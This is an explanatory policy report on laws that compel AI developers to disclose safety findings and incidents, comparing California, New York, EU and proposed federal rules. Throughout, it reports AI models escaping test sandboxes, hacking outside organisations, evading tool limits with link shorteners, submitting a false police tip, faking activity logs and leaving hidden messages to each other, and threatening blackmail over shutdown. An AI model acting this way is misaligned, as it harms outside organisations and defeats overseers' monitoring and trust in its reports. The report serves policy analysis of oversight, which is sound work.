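# Compelled Disclosure of AI Safety Research: What Regulators Could Require and How Disclosure Duties Have Worked in Other Sectors

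## What counts as AI safety research, and why companies keep some of it back

AI safety research is work to find out whether an AI model could cause serious harm and to build safeguards against that harm. Much of the research on the most capable models happens inside the companies that train them, and those companies largely decide what outsiders hear about it. Governments have begun to limit that choice through disclosure duties, which are legal obligations to give specified information to the public, a regulator, an auditor or competitors. These duties can cover much more than published papers. A safety finding is any result that gives evidence about whether a model is dangerous or a safeguard works, and it may exist only as a test log or an internal memo.

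On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where people can send Philadelphia police tips about unsolved killings, and wrote that it might have information about one of the murders. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October. They then found it in their records and confirmed that it had gone to spam. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The tip seems to have done no damage, but without Anthropic's account of where it came from, the police would have had no reason to examine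 it.

### What a law could compel, and who would receive it

The false tip is the kind of event covered by an incident report, in which a company says what went wrong and when. A law could also require test results, which a company produces by trying to make its own model misbehave. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports one such result. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

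An internal risk assessment uses this sort of evidence to judge whether the danger is acceptable. Anthropic (2025) published one, arguing that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

Safety methods are techniques for making a model safe or checking that it is, and other developers could use them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that watches a model during testing. When the model aggressively tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A rival could take the general design from that description. To rebuild the classifier properly, it would also want the examples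 Anthropic used to train it and its rate of false alarms. Regulators who required companies to share methods would have to decide how much of this to include.

The effects of disclosure depend on who receives the information. Publication lets any researcher check a finding, but it also informs attackers and cannot be undone. A regulator can keep a report confidential, compare it with other companies' reports and act on it, provided its staff have the expertise to understand it. An independent verifier, an outside body that checks a developer's claims against its unpublished records, can give the public a conclusion without releasing those records. Competitors have the most use for safety methods, but they are also the recipients a company least wants.

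Most current rules require companies to report test results, incidents and risk assessments to the public or a regulator. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two regimes built around safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Companies that sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. A framework has to describe safeguards, so it may reveal the outline of a method. But its purpose is to show that a company manages its own risks, and the rules require little disclosure of techniques that would help other companies manage theirs.

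Outsiders may learn little even from the documents that the rules cover. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to check later whether they kept their word. The scores measure what companies put on paper, and actual practice may be better or worse.

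### Why findings stay inside the company

The most common reason companies keep safety research back is probably that writing up a result takes time researchers could spend on the next one. Small improvements may not seem worth that time.

Competition is another reason companies keep some safety research back. Business customers pay for reliability, so a technique that stops a model from misbehaving can help sell the model, at least while rivals lack the technique. This reason applies best to everyday faults. A customer gains little from choosing the vendor least likely to cause a global catastrophe, since everyone bears that risk whichever vendor the customer picks.

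Companies also keep research back to avoid embarrassment. When Anthropic published experiments in which Claude threatened to blackmail a user who planned to switch it off, much of the press coverage was hostile. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a commentary on the episode, commended the company's openness and guessed that most other developers would rather keep such an admission quiet, which is plausible. Legal exposure is another reason, because a record showing that a company knew of a fault before someone was hurt can greatly help the injured person's case.

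Some findings are dangerous to publish. Attackers can use a working jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, until the developer fixes the weakness. Safety research can also speed up the development of more capable models. Researchers intended reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make models behave as people want, and it later made commercial chatbots practical. In such cases, withholding research may benefit the public as well as the company. But when a company says a finding is too dangerous to release, outsiders usually cannot tell whether its real reason is danger, competition or embarrassment.

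### The evidence on what goes unpublished

Direct evidence about AI companies is limited, and much of it is anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad, including on safety. A former policy researcher at OpenAI has said that it became increasingly difficult to publish work on a problem without also publishing a solution.

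Other insiders give a different account. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, had mostly been free to publish. Staff at Anthropic have described a policy of publishing safety work even at commercial cost, though not all of it. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and some of their recollections go back to 2023. Their accounts show that unpublished safety research exists, but not how much there is or how often it was held back for a worse reason than lack of time.

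The best-documented parallel comes from autonomous vehicles. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who work with crash and near-crash data, each at a different organisation, for 50 to 90 minutes each in 2023. All twelve agreed that sharing data would be useful. One complained about the number of autonomous cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "collecting the same data over and over". The interviewees also gave little weight to the usual explanations for not sharing, such as privacy and the size of the datasets. Most already blurred faces, and they thought existing tools could handle the volume of data.

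Companies were reluctant to share crash datasets because they reveal so much. The events a company chooses to record show what it has learned to regard as dangerous. One engineer's team, for example, had worked out that a person lying on the ground was a good sign of a collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist. A competitor might infer the design of sensors and machine-learning models, including ones not yet on sale, from the data's format and labels. The recorded failures show the cars' weaknesses, and some records bear on who was legally at fault. The datasets are also expensive to assemble. One company employed some 600 to 700 people just to label data. The data is commercially valuable because, as Hauke Sandhaus explained in Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data*, a company that has it can much more easily train its cars not to repeat the error.

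That logic probably carries over to AI models. The prompts that broke a safeguard are useful for repairing it, but they also show rivals and attackers where it is weak. Still, the study is small. The researchers recruited through personal networks, which may have favoured people more willing than most to talk, and they heard only Western views. Their evidence is also what twelve employees believe about why their employers keep quiet, rather than a record of the decisions themselves.

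Sandhaus and colleagues also observe that AV companies share little beyond the legal minimum, and that even the fullest public datasets omit details such as the car's speed at the moment of the crash. Missing data was still a complaint in July 2026, when, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wanted the federal regulator to make every company disclose the miles its vehicles drive. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without that figure. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, supported fuller reporting, so companies do not always resist it. Legislation in Congress had stalled.

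Two scorecards attempt to measure openness across the AI industry. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports the results of an index that scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. In December 2025 thirteen companies averaged 40, down from an average of 58 in 2024. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, since the researchers revised their indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is harder to attribute to those changes, because the company released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do. The researchers found the whole industry opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects on society, but a company could disclose all of these and still withhold a bad test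 result.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more relevant. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
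| Z.ai | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

No company scored lower on information sharing than it did overall. This offers limited reassurance, because the information-sharing grade covers not only whether a company reports serious incidents to governments, but also whether it has signed voluntary commitments, answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither scorecard can include results that no outsider has seen.

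### What companies publish of their own accord

Developers voluntarily publish a great deal of safety work, some of it unflattering. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. The earliest incident dated from April, and the organisations had not detected any of the intrusions.

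Anthropic published its account on 30 July and encouraged other laboratories to run similar reviews. It said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which would see all the transcripts. Anthropic withheld most of them from the public to protect the organisations that Claude had broken into. The July account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or goals. In a follow-up that September, Anthropic judged the models more harshly, calling their actions misaligned, and released one transcript so that others could build on the analysis. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 test runs of Anthropic and OpenAI models.

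This record suggests that companies don't publish only what makes them look good. It is much less informative about what they hold back, since nobody outside the companies knows how many findings the published ones came from. The most detailed admissions here also come from the two companies with the highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, which makes them a poor guide to how the other companies behave.

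### The arguments over compulsion

One argument for compulsion is that companies will otherwise tend to share less than would be best for everyone, even with well-meaning people in charge. A developer that reports a fault has to write it up and face bad press and legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to rivals, their customers and the public. That benefit can be large. In July 2026, Anthropic went looking for its own incidents because OpenAI had admitted to one. Had OpenAI said nothing, the organisations that Claude entered in the spring might never have found out. A general duty would also make candour less damaging for companies, because a developer that reports a failure looks less unusual when all its competitors must do the same. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, favours requirements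 to publish information, along with third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events, an approach it calls "trust but verify".

One argument against a duty to disclose is that a company that must hand over whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard. Formal models of withholding make this worry more precise. Companies have less to gain from inventing safety methods if rivals receive them for free. Lawmakers would also have to define safety research, and a company could avoid the definition by classifying the work as product development. Some of these objections are weaker when the recipient is not the public. A confidential report to a regulator does not help attackers unless it leaks, and developers can already exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the incentive to look less hard can remain whoever the recipient is, because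 no one can demand the results of a test that a company never ran.

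## What AI laws in force already make developers disclose

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul approved it only on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act closely into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. All three state laws combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

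In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 53 requires most providers of these models to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which roughly means they are powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies and may face more requests for information, according to *Frontier AI safety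 regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff.

### Who has to disclose

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), smaller frontier developers must publish only basic information with each new model, none of it a safety finding: the developer's web address and a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

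Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. But SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored this duty would not face a fine under the law. This could include a start-up that had raised billions of dollars to train a very powerful model but had not yet sold much.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and it has no revenue test, though the AI Office can grant a waiver.

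| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public documents | Safety framework; report with each new model | Similar, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Confidential documents | Summaries of risk from internal use | Similar | Full framework and model report |
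| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ more than the duties do. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above California's revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. California's Attorney General could seek a separate fine for each violation, but it would take many violations to match the EU's maximum.

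### Published frameworks and model reports

SB 53 requires safety frameworks to cover only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) objected that this leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. SB 53 therefore lets a company keep its research on those subjects private. The EU code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

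Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The law does not set the thresholds or specify which tests to run, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a weak approach. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

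A large developer must follow its published framework or risk a fine. This makes a formerly voluntary promise legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found is legally safer than a firm commitment.

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, critics alleged that OpenAI had released a model without following its own framework. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, complained that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed them. If that defence works, companies will benefit from writing unclear criteria. A developer can also change its framework. The law gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and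 its reasons, so the public may learn of a looser rule only after the company has started using it.

The second public document is the transparency report, which is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Many companies already publish a "system card", a long document describing a model's abilities and test results, and this satisfies the law if it contains the required information.

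The word "summaries" in SB 53 gives developers wide discretion over how much detail to publish. Suppose a developer tested a hundred times whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the model gave dangerous help four times. The developer's report might say only that it had tested for biological risk and found the risk acceptable with safeguards in place. SB 53 does not clearly require the developer to disclose how often the model gave dangerous help, let alone the prompts or the model's answers. The main constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that described those results as reassuring might violate the ban, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also lets companies redact some information, such as trade secrets.

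The duty to publish a transparency report begins with deployment, which SB 53 defines as making a model available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is.

### What regulators receive in confidence

This gap matters because companies' internal models are often more capable than the ones they sell, and may run with fewer safeguards (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). SB 53 partly fills the gap by requiring a confidential filing. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

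A summary of an assessment is two steps away from the safety findings. Researchers test the model and record what it did, the company judges what the results imply about catastrophic risk, and then somebody condenses that judgement for the state. A worrying result can be left out at either of the last two steps without anyone lying, because the company may honestly believe it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena also warn that companies have a reason to do a less thorough risk assessment if a duty to report depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

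Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal deployments companies should disclose. They drew up their own list of questions, which gives a good idea of what a lawful summary could omit:

- How long do the models usually work without a human steering them?
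- What proportion of changes to the training process for new models does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it?
- How much of the company's computing power for running models goes to internal ones?

Charnock and colleagues recognise that some answers would be useful to competitors or attackers, so they propose publishing broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. California already has a confidential channel for this, so the state could probably ask for more information without exposing companies much further.

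Few officials will see the summaries of internal use that California receives. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and limits access to staff who need to know the contents. The law expressly allows the state to share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since the summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security. They fear that in Illinois, for example, reports will stay with a state agency that can do little with them.

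The EU model report covers the research in much more depth. A company that has signed the code must give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and gives the results of its evaluations. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Because the samples are random, the company cannot pick the most flattering ones, and officials can judge whether it has described the model's behaviour fairly. The company must also report how it has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models.

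The code also sets standards for the research itself. Evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and access to the model, which may include a version with most of its safeguards removed. The code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. Companies must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless a new model is at least as safe as an earlier one. These provisions make it harder for a company to comply by testing very little. Signatories need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public sees much less of what the research finds.

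### When an incident becomes reportable

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

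Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it led to a death or injury.

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was the first big test of this definition. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities when the models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Nobody died, so only the fourth category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena assessed whether the attack met that category's conditions. They thought it had arguably happened outside an evaluation designed to produce the behaviour, because OpenAI was testing for hacking inside a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They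 were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the attack had done limited financial damage.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting (Mission Local, 2026). Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. They found that the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents, copies of the models working semi-independently, had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack.

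Faking activity logs looks much like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The incident would also have to meet the condition about catastrophic risk, so the state may still have been right. But the order of events shows a flaw in the rule. A main purpose of a reporting rule is to let officials know when to investigate, yet whether this incident was reportable depended partly on facts that emerged only from a detailed investigation.

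Officials would not have learned much from an SB 53 report anyway. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still need to know, such as how strong the test environment was, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

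The EU requires more detail. Signatories of the code must explain the chain of events and the root cause. Their first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

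The EU's difficulty is again the definition: the AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observed that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A cyberattack that does little damage may not fit any of these categories, even though the code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The act also may not cover unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is using for research or development before putting them on the market. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

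LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* gives two more cases from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and favours interpreting the reporting duty in light of its purpose, which would cover more incidents.

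### The Anthropic website incidents

The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police was one of a larger group of incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts them into four types. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

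The false tip almost certainly did not meet California's definition. It injured nobody and did not involve stolen weights. The deception was aimed at the police, and the fourth category covers only deception against the developer. SB 53 may not have applied to the model at all. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models, and if it took no more than 10^26 operations to train, it is not a frontier model. In that case SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents.

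Running commands on someone else's server is closer to what worries lawmakers, since SB 53 treats an AI cyberattack without human oversight as one route to catastrophic risk. But an incident is reportable under that heading only if catastrophic harm followed, and none did. Getting to data behind a token or a fee isn't reportable under that heading either, because it also led to no catastrophic harm.

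Claude's use of link shorteners comes nearest to the fourth category. Claude was evading a limit on its own tool, and a shortened link disguises the address it leads to, so one could argue that this was a deceptive way around the developer's controls. It would be much harder to argue that it demonstrated a material increase in the risk of mass death or a billion dollars of damage. Under the law as written, Anthropic therefore probably had no duty to report any of the four types to California.

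The EU's definition gives much the same result. A tip that went to spam did not seriously harm anyone's health, property or rights. The server commands might count as a cybersecurity breach under the code, but Anthropic would then have to decide whether the breach was "serious", and it has already judged the impact minimal. It named none of the organisations and gave few details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders can therefore do little to check that judgement.

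The Philadelphia police objected mainly to the delay, and the laws would have done little to prevent it even if the tip had qualified. SB 53's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one still has 15 days to report it. The law does not require developers to look for incidents within any set time. Reports under SB 53 and the EU rules also go to public authorities responsible for AI or emergencies, and developers have no general duty to tell the affected organisation.

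A company can take months to discover an incident even when it is searching hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 that the company found only in August. Its July review of about 141,000 test records had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. A shorter reporting deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, would not have shortened the seven months before discovery.

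### The first year under SB 53

There is still little public evidence on how well companies are complying. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports with anonymised totals for the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This duty does not cover the summaries of internal use. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, had already argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

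The published documents are easier to find, but it is hard to know how far the law is responsible for them. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. Anthropic says it issues a system card with each model and, under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a risk report every three to six months. The law's clearest contribution is to make it harder for such companies to stop, and to put the same duties on large developers that were less open. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems a reasonable argument for leaving the contents of a framework flexible, but a less persuasive one for an incident rule that misses the year's most serious incidents.

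The first year's record is weakest on incident reporting. The public first heard of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed unauthorised access by their own models, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these events, and what the public knows about them comes from the companies, the victims, journalists and researchers whom the companies let in. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The spokesperson is right, and requiring a report of every incident could overwhelm a state agency with trivial ones, but an attack by hundreds of AI agents on an outside company is not trivial.

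OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, concluded that the law was too weak and in August asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is more favourable and calls the law a critical first step. But it treats basic questions as open: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

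Attorney General Rob Bonta has handled most of the enforcement. His office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November Bonta sued the company. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports his central allegation, that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. It would have been difficult to sue OpenAI for failing to report the attack, because the state had already said the company did not have to report it.

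## What proposed laws would add, and which findings they would still miss

OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set national disclosure duties for frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models were responsible. One of those colleagues, Erin Houchin, called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

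The bill takes much of its structure and wording from SB 53, but companies would report to a new federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
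| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; quarterly summary of risk from internal use; annual audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

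The federal bill would catch more of the heavily funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue test misses, but not all of them. A developer that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or report on internal use. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, the law could not be extended to those models.

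### What companies would have to report

SB 53 requires the transparency report for a new model to include summaries of risk assessments, while the bill requires "information relating to" each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results. The bill's wording could be read as requiring more detail, but its next paragraph calls the same material "summaries". A developer with worrying test results could therefore still argue that one reassuring sentence was enough. Companies in the lowest tier could also avoid reporting assessments altogether, because they must report only those carried out under a safety framework, and the bill does not require them to have one.

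Developers may redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and their "risk-prevention mechanisms", as well as anything whose disclosure would endanger public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction and send the full text to the Under Secretary, who could then check whether the reason was genuine. The bill forbids false statements in a transparency report only if the developer makes them knowingly.

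The bill's rule on internal use repeats California's almost word for word. A large developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of its risk assessment, normally every three months. The bill does not say what the assessment must examine, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must explain how a company decides whether to use a model internally. Strict framework requirements could make the summaries more informative.

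The largest change is to incident reporting. SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, and the FRONTIER Act would drop that condition. On a natural reading, the Hugging Face attack, in which models escaped their test environment, would then be reportable. The developer would have 72 hours from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery under SB 53.

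The bill does not define loss of control. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company would surely qualify, but so might a single agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a file, and a cautious company could report hundreds of such minor incidents. The reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could ask to receive them, but the public would see only anonymised totals in an annual report to Congress, starting in 2028.

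A developer that broke these rules would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, and fines for a single continuing violation of the American bill could reach that sum after 300 days. The American bill's fines would apply to all three tiers, whereas SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers.

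### What the states would give up

In exchange for these duties, the bill would pre-empt state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. A court might read "new" as sparing laws already in force. The sponsors evidently intend otherwise, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

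A discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have pre-empted state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The July bill covers a narrower set of subjects but has no end date. It also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections.

The sponsors argue that one national standard is better than fifty different state laws. So far there are only three state laws, and they are much alike. But later laws may differ more, and a company that trains one model for the whole country can reasonably argue that it should have to report on that model only once.

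The bill bars more state reporting requirements than it replaces. States could not require reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which would include a safeguard that stopped working without causing harm. The federal list of reportable incidents has no such category. The ban also seems to protect any company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If Claude Haiku 4.5 is below that threshold, neither the federal government nor any state could have used a law aimed at AI developers to require a report about its false murder tip. States would keep their generally applicable laws, such as those on fraud.

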